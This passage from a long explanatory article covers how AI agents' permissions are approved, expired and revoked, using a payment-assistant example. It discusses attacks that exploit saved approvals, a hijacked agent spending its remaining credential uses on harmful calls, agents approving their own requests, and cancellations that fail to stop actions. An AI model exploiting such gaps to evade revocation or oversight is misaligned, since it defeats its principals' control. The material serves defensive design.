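The saved rule also omits the reason for the approval. Codex saves the opening words of the command in a file that applies to all the user's projects, but does not record the task or project in which the user approved it. Across the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, saved approvals raised the success rate of simulated attacks by up to 35.1 percentage points.

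### Narrower memories and better questions

An approval can expire with the task that needed it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes Portico, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools. Each task has a written contract listing the files the agent may use from the start, those it may request later and the events that end each temporary permission. Suppose an agent is adding a time limit to one file and finds that it must also change a second. When it asks for access, Portico checks the contract and issues a temporary handle for that file. Once the tests pass, Portico withdraws the handle and rejects any later attempt to use it. The agent can't extend the permission by claiming that it still needs the file, or end it by announcing that it has finished, because Portico relies on trusted events, such as a test run that it launched itself.

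Portico blocked all ten attempts to reuse a permission after it had ended, while an otherwise identical system without expiry allowed all ten. That follows almost directly from the design. The more informative result is that both systems completed the same tasks, so expiry didn't get in the way of the work in these small tests. Santos-Grueiro also found that hiding permissions the agent couldn't use reduced the forbidden actions it proposed from 84 to 67 over four tasks.

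With this kind of expiry, Ana's approval of the £505 payment would end when the bank paid the June invoice, even if that happened on Tuesday. But somebody has to write the contract, or check one that software has drafted from the task, and Ana would have to approve the same kind of payment again next month.

OpenCode binds an approval to a project, so the user answers only once in each project, but the approval still applies when the task changes within that project. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents a more flexible system, ConLeash, which reuses an approval only within set limits on the tool and its arguments. For example, Ana might approve payments of up to £520 to Acme's existing account. She then has to judge a rule about future payments, which is harder than judging the payment in front of her.

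A better preview can help a person judge a single payment. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are acceptable, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the full rows.

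They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on cases like this, with 20 people using each of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The same, with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
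| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In this example, the user read a statement that the attachment contained raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the further gain from summarising them could be due to chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the log or the summary.

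The fuller screens took about twice as long as the short description and required more effort. The extra time and effort are reasonable for a bank transfer but probably not for a hundred file edits a day, where people might soon skim the summaries too. The software also has to work out the effect correctly, but Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test. And a preview protects Ana only if the system then does exactly what it showed her.

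If the assistant controls Ana's browser, it may be able to click the approval button itself. If the bank sends the request to her phone instead, the assistant can't answer it unless it also has access to the phone. The bank can also take the payee and amount directly from the payment order, so Ana doesn't have to trust the assistant's description. However, she needs to have the phone with her, and a payment that the assistant prepares overnight has to wait until she wakes up. She can also still approve a request without reading it.

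A system can instead predict what the user would say. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) bases its predictions on a person's earlier answers and those of similar people. In its user study, 203 people in the United States decided what data an imagined future assistant could share with particular apps. They could always allow the sharing, always refuse it, or answer for now and ask to see the question again. According to a summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), answers varied widely between people, and the same person might share their location with one app but not with another. A prediction therefore needs to account for both the person and the situation.

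Prediction saves Ana the most effort, but she may not notice a wrong guess until the money is gone. Her earlier answers may also be a poor guide to what she wants. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers were approving about 95% of the dangerous commands, and a system that learned from those answers would have approved such commands too.

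## Revocation and the time it takes to reach every check

On Wednesday at 10:12, after the broken parts arrive, Ana opens her banking app and removes the assistant's access. The app notifies the issuer, which marks the grant as withdrawn. But the assistant obtained an hour-long access token at 10:00, and the bank's payment system checks only a token's signature and expiry time. When the assistant presents the token with the £480 invoice at 10:30, the system pays the invoice. It will continue to accept the token until 11:00.

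The time between a revocation and the moment a given service stops honouring the credential is the staleness window. If Ana revokes at time r and service s stops accepting the credential at time t(s), then

window(s) = t(s) − r

The window at the payment system is 48 minutes. Suppose the grant also covers a folder of invoices, and the folder's software checks each token with the issuer but caches the result for five minutes. The window there is at most five minutes. Ana's withdrawal is complete only when the longest window has closed.

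Engineers have several ways to shorten the window. Each depends on some system being reachable at a particular moment:

| Method | Longest window | What must be reachable | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The token's remaining life | The issuer, at each renewal | The assistant loses access when its token expires |
| Lookup on each use | The life of a remembered answer | The issuer, at each payment | The bank refuses every payment, or pays without checking |
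| Published status list | The time between new lists, plus the time a service keeps its copy | The list's host, at each download | The bank uses an old list, or refuses |
| Pushed signal | Delivery time | The service, when the issuer sends the signal | The bank goes on accepting the token |
| Removable intermediary | None, except for requests already past it | The intermediary, at every use | No request gets through |

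A system that refuses requests when it can't check them fails closed, and one that accepts them fails open.

### Revoking at the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for a program to revoke its own tokens. The assistant sends the token to an address the issuer provides for this purpose, and the issuer confirms that it issued the token to this program and then invalidates it. This is useful when somebody logs out or uninstalls an app, but less useful against an agent that an attacker has redirected, because nobody can rely on that agent to give up its token. The standard recognises that users may also withdraw their grants themselves, as Ana does with a tap in the banking app, but leaves the method to each issuer.

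The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. If an issuer can't revoke access tokens, cancelling the refresh token prevents the next renewal but leaves the current access token working. A program that cancels only its access token may still have a refresh token it can use to get a new one.

The issuer sends the same success code for a token it has just revoked and for a string it doesn't recognise, so a program that submits the wrong token may record the right one as revoked. If the issuer replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the program must assume the token still exists and try again later. Likewise, a banking app should not show Ana "access removed" until the issuer has confirmed it. If she taps the button on a train with no signal, the request hasn't reached the issuer and the access is still in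 place.

Lodderstedt and his co-authors call invalidation immediate, but add that it may reach some of the issuer's servers before others. For self-contained tokens, which a service can check without contacting the issuer, they suggest only short lifetimes or a private arrangement between issuer and service, for which no standard existed in 2013.

### Letting the token run out

A lease is a credential that expires unless its holder renews it. The assistant's hourly access token is one example. Once Ana has revoked the grant, the issuer refuses the next renewal, and the current token expires on its own. If people revoke at random moments, the average window between revocation and expiry is half the token's lifetime, or half an hour for an hourly token.

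The payment system needs only an accurate clock to enforce the expiry time, so it will reject the token on time even if the issuer, the network and Ana's phone have all failed. Shorter token lives require more frequent renewals. An agent that works around the clock renews an hourly token 24 times a day and a one-minute token 1,440 times a day. If tokens last only a minute, a two-minute outage at the issuer also cuts off every agent whose grant is still valid.

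### Asking the issuer, or reading its list

The payment system can instead check a token with its issuer each time it receives one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised this check. The issuer's reply has a field called "active", set to true or false. For an active token, the reply can also include the scope, the expiry time and the person who authorised it. For a revoked token, the reply should contain only "active" set to false, so that it doesn't reveal the reason. The payment system has to identify itself before it can check a token, because otherwise a stranger could submit guesses until one came back as active.

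Checking a token with its issuer works for self-contained tokens as well as opaque ones. But every payment then depends on the issuer, so services often cache the answers. Richer warns that a revoked token may keep working until the cached answer is replaced, and lets highly sensitive services turn caching off. A service must never keep an answer past the token's expiry. The bank decides whether to reuse an answer for an extra five minutes, although Ana carries some of the risk.

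Published status lists need fewer messages than looking up each token. In the IETF's Token Status List design, each token contains the web address of a file and a position in it. The file is a signed, compressed string of bits, and a 1 in that position means the issuer has revoked the token. At one bit per token, a list of a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression, so the payment system can download the whole list and check tokens against its own copy. Unlike with a lookup, the issuer doesn't find out which tokens the payment system is checking. But if the issuer publishes a new list every five minutes and the payment system fetches one every ten, the payment system can keep accepting a revoked token for up to fifteen minutes.

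### Sending the news to every service

With a pushed signal, the issuer notifies a service without waiting for it to check. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets an issuer and a service set up a stream of signed messages about security events. A companion specification, CAEP (Continuous Access Evaluation Profile), defines the messages, including one that ends a session and one that reports a changed password or key. The Foundation approved both as final specifications in September 2025. That settled the format, but services don't have to join a stream, and a signal has no effect at a bank that doesn't listen for it.

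When a service receives no signals, either nobody has revoked anything or the stream has broken, so the framework lets the service request a test message. Even so, a payment system that was offline when Ana's signal went out will accept her assistant's token until the issuer delivers the signal or the token expires. Pushed signals usually shorten the time a revoked token keeps working, but the token's expiry still sets the maximum.

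South describes a related protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, which lets a login provider directly order a service to end a user's access. The same white paper distinguishes revoking an agent's credentials from removing the agent's identity. A company might cancel every token an agent holds but leave the agent registered in the company's directory and named on access lists at a dozen services. Anyone who later gets control of that registration may be able to obtain new tokens. The paper recommends that the company delete the identity itself and broadcast the deletion so that each service can clear its lists.

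Despite these tools, South calls revocation "largely unsolved" in systems where agents pass authority on to other agents, because nothing reliably carries the withdrawal down the chain. The paper notes that revoking a bearer token can be difficult even with one agent and one token.

### Three decades of web certificates

Web certificates have used most of these methods at some point. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website, and a browser checks it before setting up an encrypted connection. If a thief copies the site's private key, the certificate authority (the organisation that issued the certificate) has to revoke the certificate, and news of the revocation has to reach billions of browsers.

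Authorities first published lists of revoked certificates, which grew too large for browsers to download regularly. Under OCSP, a lookup protocol introduced in 1999, the browser instead queried the authority about each certificate, which slowed down pages and revealed to the authority which sites people were visiting. If no answer came, browsers mostly accepted the certificate, because otherwise a fault at one authority would have made thousands of websites unreachable. But a thief who could intercept a user's connection could usually block the lookup too, so the check tended to fail in the situation it was meant for. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, switched off its OCSP service in August 2025 and now publishes only lists. Firefox downloads revocation data in a compressed form small enough to keep on every computer.

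Certificate lifetimes have been getting shorter. In 2012 the industry's rules allowed five years, and from 2020 browsers accepted at most 398 days. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on these rules, voted to reduce the maximum to 200 days in March 2026, 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days and contain no revocation information. Even a browser that has never received a revocation list could accept one of these for at most about six days after it should have been revoked.

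Software that renews certificates automatically made this practical. But if that software breaks, a site now has days or weeks before it becomes unreachable, instead of years. A six-day lifetime would be far too long for the tokens used in Ana's payments, but agents already renew their tokens automatically, so issuers can make them expire much sooner without Ana having to do anything.

### Something in between that can be removed

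These methods all leave a token in circulation and then try to make services stop accepting it. In an older approach, the agent never holds direct access.

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, started from a program A that gives program B a capability for some object. B can copy the capability and pass the copies on. If A later trusts B less, it can hand over a weaker capability, but B still has the old one. A could search B's memory for copies, except that B may be moving them around during the search and may already have given some away. The system could forbid copying, but then B couldn't even hand the capability to a subroutine. Or the object's owner could change the object's identifier, which would make every outstanding capability useless at once. (Changing a database password has much the same effect today, and it locks out the honest programs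 along with the thief.)

Most protection systems of the time already offered a way around this with a "caretaker", a small program that holds the real capability. A gives B access only to the caretaker, which forwards B's requests to the object. To revoke B's access, A weakens or removes the caretaker's capability, and B's copies stop working wherever they are. To be able to cut off several programs separately, A sets up one caretaker for each.

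Redell didn't consider the caretaker a full solution, and went on to propose a new capability system with revocation built in. He noted that every access through the caretaker takes an extra call, which may take much longer than the access itself when reading a piece of memory. B also has to deal with a program in place of, say, a file, and may have to make its requests differently. He considered a version with less overhead, in which B gets a pointer to a slot where A keeps the capability, and A revokes access by emptying the slot. A must never use that slot again, because B's old pointer would then lead to whatever A put there. A credential broker has the same problem. If Ana removes the token behind the handle "supplier-payments" and later stores another supplier's token under that name, any program that kept the old handle can use the new token.

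Many computer scientists continued to believe that capability systems can't revoke access, and Miller and colleagues collected examples of the claim from as late as 2001. They answered it with a pair of forwarders that work much like a caretaker. Ana gives her assistant the first, F, and keeps control of the second, R. A request to F passes through R to the bank. When Ana tells R to stop, R drops its connection. The assistant still holds F but can no longer use it to reach the bank. The assistant could share only F, so everyone it shared with loses access too.

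They concede that the old objection is partly right, because this method removes the access a capability gave but not the capability itself. They also grant that the objection is correct for capabilities that work like copyable keys, as bearer tokens do. What Ana can do therefore depends on where the token is. If the assistant itself sends the token to the bank, she has to wait for one of the other methods to reach the payment system. If a broker keeps the token and the assistant has only a handle, she can cut the assistant off at the broker, provided there is no copy of the token in another file.

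Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, trace the supposed proofs that revocation is impossible to a narrow style of analysis, which considers only how a system arranges access and not what programs such as forwarders do with it. In a 2015 mailing-list post, the security researcher Peter Gutmann objected that one can "demolish" all sorts of myths with carefully picked examples and theoretical solutions that needn't work in practice. That seems too harsh here, since Miller and colleagues name operating systems that used forwarders this way, and two of them, KeyKOS and EROS, stored where each forwarder led to save the extra step. The practical weakness is that when a broker is down, the assistant can't pay anybody, even though Ana has revoked nothing.

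### Old permissions and new documents

A broker for one person can keep its rules on one machine. Google's permission system, Zanzibar, checks permissions, such as whether a user may open a document, for Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other services. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe how it handles trillions of access lists. To respond quickly, it keeps copies of the lists in more than 30 places around the world, and a change takes some seconds to reach all of them. A service that checks permission on every use can therefore still get an outdated answer.

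"Zanzibar: Google's Consistent, Global Authorization System" describes the "new enemy" problem, in which someone who has lost access can still see new content because the system checks an old access list or applies changes in the wrong order. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's access list, then asks Charlie to add something to the document. If the nearest server checks a copy of the list from before Bob's removal, Bob can open the document and read what Charlie added. Or suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder, then asks Charlie to move new documents into it. If the system applies the two changes in the wrong order, the new documents briefly inherit a list that still includes Bob.

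Always consulting the very latest list would solve this, but many checks would then have to wait for a server on another continent. Zanzibar attaches a time to the content instead:

1. When Charlie saves his addition, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may make it. Zanzibar checks this against the latest list.
2. With its answer it returns a "zookie", a token containing a time later than every change to the list so far, including Bob's removal. The document service stores the zookie together with the new text.
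3. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie along with its question. Zanzibar may use any copy of the list that is at least as recent as the zookie.

The check therefore happens at a time T ≥ T(new text) > T(removal), so it must account for Bob's removal. This requires the underlying database to timestamp every change in the order the changes really happened, even when Alice and Charlie coordinated by telephone.

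Most checks stay fast because most documents haven't changed recently. Pang and colleagues report that requests with zookies more than ten seconds old, which a nearby server can usually answer, outnumbered those with fresher zookies by about a hundred to one. Half of the requests with older zookies took about 3 milliseconds or less. Zanzibar also has to be running almost all the time, because Google's services refuse access when they get no answer. Over three years, it was available more than 99.999% of the time.

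A zookie guarantees only that the list is as new as the text. For a short while after his removal, Bob may still be able to open the old version, which does limited harm because he could have read it the day before. But a payment is a new event, so a list from 10:11 is too old for checking a payment made at 10:13. A bank that copied Google's design should handle each payment like Charlie's edit and check it against the latest list, however far away that list is stored.

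### Counting uses instead of minutes

The faster an agent works, the more damage it can do before a revocation takes effect. If the delay is sixty seconds, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 more requests, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000. South therefore suggests credentials that work only a set number of times, to limit the harm when a revocation is late.

Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, worked out how much harm that is. He borrowed from chip design, where several processors keep copies of the same piece of memory and have to find out when one of them changes it. A credential is likewise a copy of a permission that existed earlier. He derived the largest number of calls an agent can make after a revocation under four methods, then simulated an agent making 100 calls per tick, a tick being one unit of simulated time:

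| Method | Most calls after revocation | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed notice | rate × delivery delay | 5 ticks | 500 |
| Periodic check | rate × (delay + time between checks) | 1 + 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Expiry | rate × lifetime | 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Use count | n | 50 uses | 50 |

The last bound doesn't depend on the agent's speed. If the agent has used k of its n calls when the principal revokes, it can make n − k more, which is at most n. It must then ask the issuer for a new credential, and the issuer refuses. A faster agent reaches that point sooner but gets no extra calls.

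The simulation adds little to the arithmetic. The agent runs at a constant speed, so 100 calls per tick over 60 ticks always gives 6,000 calls. The use limit's 120-fold advantage over expiry follows from setting the lifetime to 60 ticks and the limit to 50 uses. With a one-tick lifetime, expiry would have allowed 100 calls. The periodic check also had a more favourable delay than the pushed notice. With the pushed notice's five-tick delay, it would have allowed 2,800 calls.

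The methods rank differently in Parakhin's other two scenarios. One has ten agents in a chain of delegation, each acting in about half of the ticks. Use counts allowed 32.3 calls on average, compared with 14.9 for pushed notice and 29.9 for expiry. The agents were slow, and the tokens happened to have only 20 ticks left at revocation. In the other scenario, a monitor automatically revokes access when an agent suddenly speeds up. Periodic checks allowed about 11 calls, use counts 16 and pushed notice 108. Expiry allowed nearly 3,000 because the tokens were set to last longer than the simulation.

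The bound holds only if uses are counted honestly. In the simulation, the agent keeps its own count and asks for renewal when the count reaches zero. An agent under an attacker's control could skip the renewal request, and a thief with a copy of the credential could start a separate count. In a real system, the service therefore has to count the uses. If several services accept the same credential, they need a shared count, or each will allow n uses.

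If a credential is valid for n calls, renewing it adds one exchange with the issuer for every n calls. These exchanges equal 2% of calls at n = 50 and 10% at n = 10. At n = 1, every call needs a new credential, which amounts to a lookup on each use. If the issuer is unreachable, an agent can make its remaining calls and then has to stop.

The limit also applies to each credential separately. With m credentials that each allow n uses, an agent or a group of agents can make up to m × n calls after a revocation. Ten sub-agents with 50 uses each could make 500 calls, as many as the pushed notice allowed in the simulation. An issuer could divide 50 uses among the ten, but then each would have to renew its credential after five uses.

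Nor does a use count run down by itself. A credential with 50 uses left is still good a month later if the agent has been idle, so it needs an expiry date as well. With both limits, the most an agent can do after a revocation is the smaller of the two:

calls after revocation ≤ min(uses left, rate × time left)

Parakhin recommends against relying on expiry alone for agents that make more than about ten calls a second. He points out that the bound limits the number of calls, not their effect, so an attacker who knows that 50 remain will choose the 50 most harmful. Cancelling a credential also doesn't erase what the agent has already read with it.

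For Ana, a limit of 50 payments of up to £500 each would allow up to £25,000 in total. Her assistant pays only a few invoices a week, so the credential would normally expire long before it reached 50 payments, but an attacker controlling the assistant could make payments much faster. Single-use credentials would suit her better, since the few extra messages to the issuer would cost the bank almost nothing. But if the assistant fetched its next credential at 10:11 on Wednesday and the payment system doesn't check with the issuer again, the assistant could still use it to pay the £480 invoice.

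## Revoking authority that has been passed on or is already in use

Suppose the account belongs to a small firm, and Ana's colleague Ben can also authorise payments from it. Ana's assistant has passed its permission to pay the supplier, Acme, to a payment agent and to a backup agent for when the payment agent is down. Ben has separately authorised the payment agent to pay Acme. The payment agent has in turn authorised a retry agent, which resends failed payments.

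```
firm → Ana → assistant → backup agent
             assistant → payment agent → retry agent
firm → Ben ————————————→ payment agent
```

On Wednesday Ana withdraws the assistant's grant. Even if every service receives the update immediately, somebody still has to decide which of the other three agents lose access too.

### Three choices in every revocation

Database designers faced this problem long before agent designers did. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classified database systems' revocation methods along three dimensions. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) later turned the classification into rules that a computer can run.

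| Dimension | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Do agents further down the chain lose access too? | Local: no. Global: yes |
| Dominance | Does the agent also lose grants it received from others? | Weak: no. Strong: yes, if those others depend on the person revoking |
| Resilience | Does the revocation block access or just delete the grant? | Delete: it removes the grant. Negative: it adds a block, which lasts until somebody lifts it |

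Two options on each dimension make eight kinds of revocation, and the right one depends on why Ana is revoking. Cramer and colleagues give the example of an employee who moves to another job in the company. The people she authorised should normally keep their access, but should lose it if she abused her rights. If Ana is only replacing her assistant with a newer one, she can use a local revocation. The system deletes the assistant's grants to the other agents and issues the same grants directly from Ana, so those agents can keep working. If an attacker has taken over the assistant, she needs a global revocation, because the attacker may have chosen which agents it authorised.

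Dominance matters if Ana's second assistant has also authorised the first to pay Acme. A weak revocation leaves that grant in place, so the first assistant can keep paying. A strong revocation removes it, because the second assistant's authority comes only from Ana. Neither kind affects Ben's grants, since his authority comes from the firm, not through her.

After a grant is deleted, the second assistant could authorise the first one again. A negative revocation keeps the old grant on record and adds a block, which suits a temporary suspension because lifting the block restores the earlier arrangement. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, a block overrules any new grant to the same party, but in Cramer and colleagues' version, Ana's block stops only her own grants, so Ben could still authorise the assistant.

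### Keeping access while another path survives

Suppose Ana suspects an attack and wants a global revocation. Two simple methods both give wrong results:

| Agent | Cut only the assistant | Cut everything below the assistant | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | loses access | loses access | loses access |
| Backup agent | keeps access | loses access | loses access |
| Payment agent | keeps access | loses access | keeps access |
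| Retry agent | keeps access | loses access | keeps access |

Revoking only the assistant's authority leaves the backup agent able to pay Acme, although nobody with authority still wants it to. Revoking the authority of every agent below the assistant also stops the payment and retry agents, which Ben still needs.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose that an agent should keep its access as long as at least one unbroken chain of grants connects it to the original source of authority. If G is the network of grants and e is the grant that somebody withdraws, the agents that should lose access are

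lost(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that a chain of grants reaches, and the backslash means "except". Software can find which agents lose access by tracing the network twice, once with the grant and once without it. An agent loses access exactly when every chain leading to it includes that grant. In Hagström and colleagues' terms, this kind of revocation is a weak global delete.

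The system has to apply the rule to each permission separately. If Ben had authorised payments to Acme only up to £200, the payment agent should lose Ana's £500 limit and keep Ben's £200 limit. If the system left the agent's permissions unchanged because Ben still trusts it, the agent could keep using authority that Ana has withdrawn.

Another error occurs if the backup agent runs at an outside supplier, because a revocation that covers only the firm's own records will not reach it. Liu and colleagues point out that OAuth revocation happens at one issuer and that other common tools also work only within one administrative domain.

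They tested these methods on LangGraph, a framework for building systems of several agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input, recorded which agents called which, and treated each call as a grant of authority. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. They then simulated 1,960 withdrawals of a single grant. Revoking everything below the grant gave the correct result in only 35.7% of cases, and revoking only within one organisation did so in 49.0%. In all 880 cases where agents in another organisation should also have lost authority, the second method failed to revoke it from them.

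VERA's perfect score means little, because its own rule defined the correct result. The workflows were also the authors' own, so the percentages don't show how often real systems make these errors. Liu and colleagues found steps with more than one incoming link in 31 of 47 graphs from open-source LangGraph applications, but those graphs show how control passes between steps, not who authorised whom.

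When several grants are revoked at the same time, the system has to remove all of them before it traces which agents still have authority. Suppose Ana withdraws her grant to the assistant just as Ben withdraws his grant to the payment agent. A system that worked out each withdrawal separately, using the network as it stood beforehand, would leave the payment agent working, because the agent would still have Ben's grant in one case and the assistant's in the other. In Liu and colleagues' random networks, combining the separate results missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21% of the combinations they tried.

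VERA also lets an outside service check the result without contacting a central authority or seeing the whole network. For each agent that keeps access, the service receives a complete chain of signed grants. For each agent that loses access, it receives a list of every grant the agent has accepted, and the agent's operator signs that list. Without the list, someone could make the payment agent appear to have lost access by leaving out Ben's grant. Checking the evidence for 2,000 agents took about half a second.

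The design still relies on operators not to sign contradictory statements, and it leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems. It also assumes that either Ana's or Ben's grant is enough on its own. If the firm required both grants, the payment agent should lose access as soon as either person withdrew theirs.

### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

To apply this rule, a system must store the grants themselves. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows why a simpler record of what each agent may do now is not enough. Suppose a firm authorises an assistant, which authorises a payment agent. A second firm does the same but also authorises its payment agent directly. The two firms' agents have identical permissions today, and a record of who can reach whom through any chain of grants would also be the same for both firms. But if each firm withdraws its grant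 to the assistant, the first payment agent should lose access and the second should keep it.

Choi and colleagues proved how much such a record can leave out. In a line of N agents, the firm authorises the first, the first authorises the second, and so on. The firm or any agent may also have directly authorised an agent further down the line. There are N(N − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, none of which changes who can reach whom. Ten agents allow 45 shortcuts, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, different networks that look the same now. Each shortcut can still determine whether an agent keeps its access after some later series of revocations.

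Distinguishing all these networks takes only one bit of storage per shortcut. However, somebody may delete a grant that looks redundant, or an agent may leave it out when it summarises its history.

Choi and colleagues tested the second risk with pairs of cases that had the same current permissions, later revocation and question, but opposite correct answers. A pair counted only if the model got both cases right. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right with the full history, and none with an extract of at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text). No model could have done better from the extracts, because they were identical within every pair.

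In another test, two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, kept their own notes. Each model received eight new events at a time, along with its previous notes, and then answered a question about a later revocation.

| Information available | Qwen: pairs correct | Gemma: pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own notes | 57 of 96 | 61 of 96 |
| The full history | 90 of 96 | 86 of 96 |
| An exact list of grants | 94 of 96 | 88 of 96 |

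The exact list would have fit within the limit on the notes in every case, so lack of space doesn't explain the gap. Some notes left out a grant that another grant depended on. Others were good enough, but the model misused them. In the cases about expired grants, Gemma's notes passed a mechanical check for 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. Larger models may keep better notes, and GPT-5.6 wasn't included in this test.

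A check outside the model blocked unauthorised actions but didn't correct the model's judgement. Qwen attempted eight such actions in 128 runs with the check, which blocked them all. It attempted another eight in 128 runs where the system only advised against them, and all eight went through. For Ana, this means the issuer should keep the exact grants in ordinary software, and no service should rely on an agent's memory of them.

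### Work already under way

Even a correct decision about who keeps access doesn't deal with what the agents have already started. By the time Ana withdraws the grant at 10:12, they may have left several things behind:

- a £480 payment in the bank's overnight queue
- a scheduled job that pays Acme on the first of each month
- a reservation that holds £480 until an agent confirms the payment
- a derived token, which the payment agent obtained in exchange for the assistant's token

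Each could still lead to a payment even if the assistant does nothing more. Ana might see that the task is cancelled, the assistant's program has ended and its token is revoked, but none of this shows that the payments have stopped.

Cancelling a task is often only a request. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, which covers long-running work, requires a server to acknowledge a cancellation but doesn't require it to stop working, so the task may still finish normally. The program that requested the cancellation may also delete its records of the task as soon as it has sent the request, and then it can't find out later what happened.

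A2A, a protocol through which agents give each other tasks, also doesn't guarantee that a task can be cancelled. pub.dev's *cancelTask method*, which documents an A2A software library, says the server will try to cancel the task but may not succeed. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for cancelling A2A tasks, says developers should expect no more updates about a cancelled task. But a payment can still go through without an update.

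For *Stop Means Stop* (2026), Khan wrote small test programs for six agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all six, an action could take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation. In the five Python frameworks, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread, which the cancellation didn't interrupt. In three of these five, Khan also tested tools that ran without a separate thread, and cancellation stopped them.

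Time limits were unreliable too. In three of the frameworks, an action took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had happened. Khan designed the programs to expose these failures, so the results show that they are possible but don't measure how often they occur. For Ana, the outcome could depend on how a developer wrote the payment tool, which she can't see.

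A program's ending is even weaker evidence that the work it started has stopped. If the assistant crashes at 10:12, the bank's queue and scheduler keep running on the bank's computers, and the payment agent keeps running wherever Ben's supplier hosts it.

Revoking a token stops services from accepting it once the revocation reaches them. But the payment agent's derived token may remain valid, and the overnight queue may never check any token again. If the bank made its final decision when it accepted the order at 10:05, revoking the token at 10:12 won't stop the order.

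### A protocol for finding out whether authority has ended

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) present a protocol for establishing that a withdrawn grant can cause no further actions, a state they call "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original grant. Ana's and Ben's grants are separate roots, so work under Ben's can continue after Ana's has ended.

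1. The issuer ends the current epoch of Ana's grant, a version number that only goes up. If the grant was in epoch 4, the issuer moves it to epoch 5 and refuses to create, renew or pass on any authority under epoch 4. In the same step, it fixes a list of the services to check and of the messages that agents have already sent each other under epoch 4.
2. The system finds all unfinished work that relies on epoch 4. This work must end unless another grant, such as Ben's, fully covers it.
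3. Each service puts up a barrier by writing an entry in its own log. After that entry, it refuses every request that relies on epoch 4. For any payment it accepted before the barrier but hadn't finished dealing with, it issues a signed receipt.
4. The services account for every message in transit. Each message has a unique number and must have exactly one recorded outcome: a listed service accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired.
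5. A separate program, the verifier, combines the services' signed reports and answers "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

The issuer and the bank's payment system needn't act at the same instant. Suppose the issuer ends the epoch at 10:12:00 and the payment system sets its barrier at 10:12:20. A payment accepted at 10:12:10 counts as made before the barrier and gets a receipt. The system refuses one that arrives at 10:12:30. It compares only entries in its own log, so its clock doesn't have to match the issuer's.

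The barrier works at the last point where the service checks authority. If the bank checks again before it runs the overnight queue, the barrier stops the £480 payment. If the bank last checked at 10:05, the payment goes ahead and the protocol can only record it.

The system must make a new authorisation decision to move work from Ana's grant to Ben's. It must confirm that Ben's grant is current and covers exactly the same remaining work, then replace one grant with the other in a single step. Otherwise the payment agent could take an order that only Ana had authorised, relabel it as Ben's and finish it. If the work needed both grants from the start, Ben's alone isn't enough and the work has to end.

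Messages need to be tracked separately because two services can both look idle while a payment order travels between them. The first has sent the order and the second hasn't received it, so each correctly reports that it has nothing waiting. Zhu and Wang match individual messages, not just totals, so that an extra message in one place can't offset a missing one elsewhere.

The verifier returns "stopped" only if it has complete evidence from every listed service. It returns "not stopped" if it has found unfinished work under the old epoch, even when other evidence is missing. It returns "cannot tell" if it has found no such work but the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Waiting longer never turns "cannot tell" into "stopped". If the bank's scheduler doesn't reply, Ana should assume that next month's payment may still happen.

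### What the tests showed

Zhu and Wang tried the protocol in 17 test cases on their own software, with harmless records in place of real payments. The most useful comparison used an action that an agent had already scheduled before anyone tried to stop it:

| What the system did | Cases | What happened to the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged a cancellation | 2 | The service accepted it both times |
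| Ended the epoch, without a barrier | 1 | The service accepted it |
| Ended the epoch and put up a barrier | 2 | The service refused it both times |

The barrier accounted for the difference, and it also worked when the researchers restarted the system and when a program started before the revocation tried to use its outdated information. The remaining cases covered problems such as missing evidence, undelivered messages and attempts to use only one of two required grants. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified.

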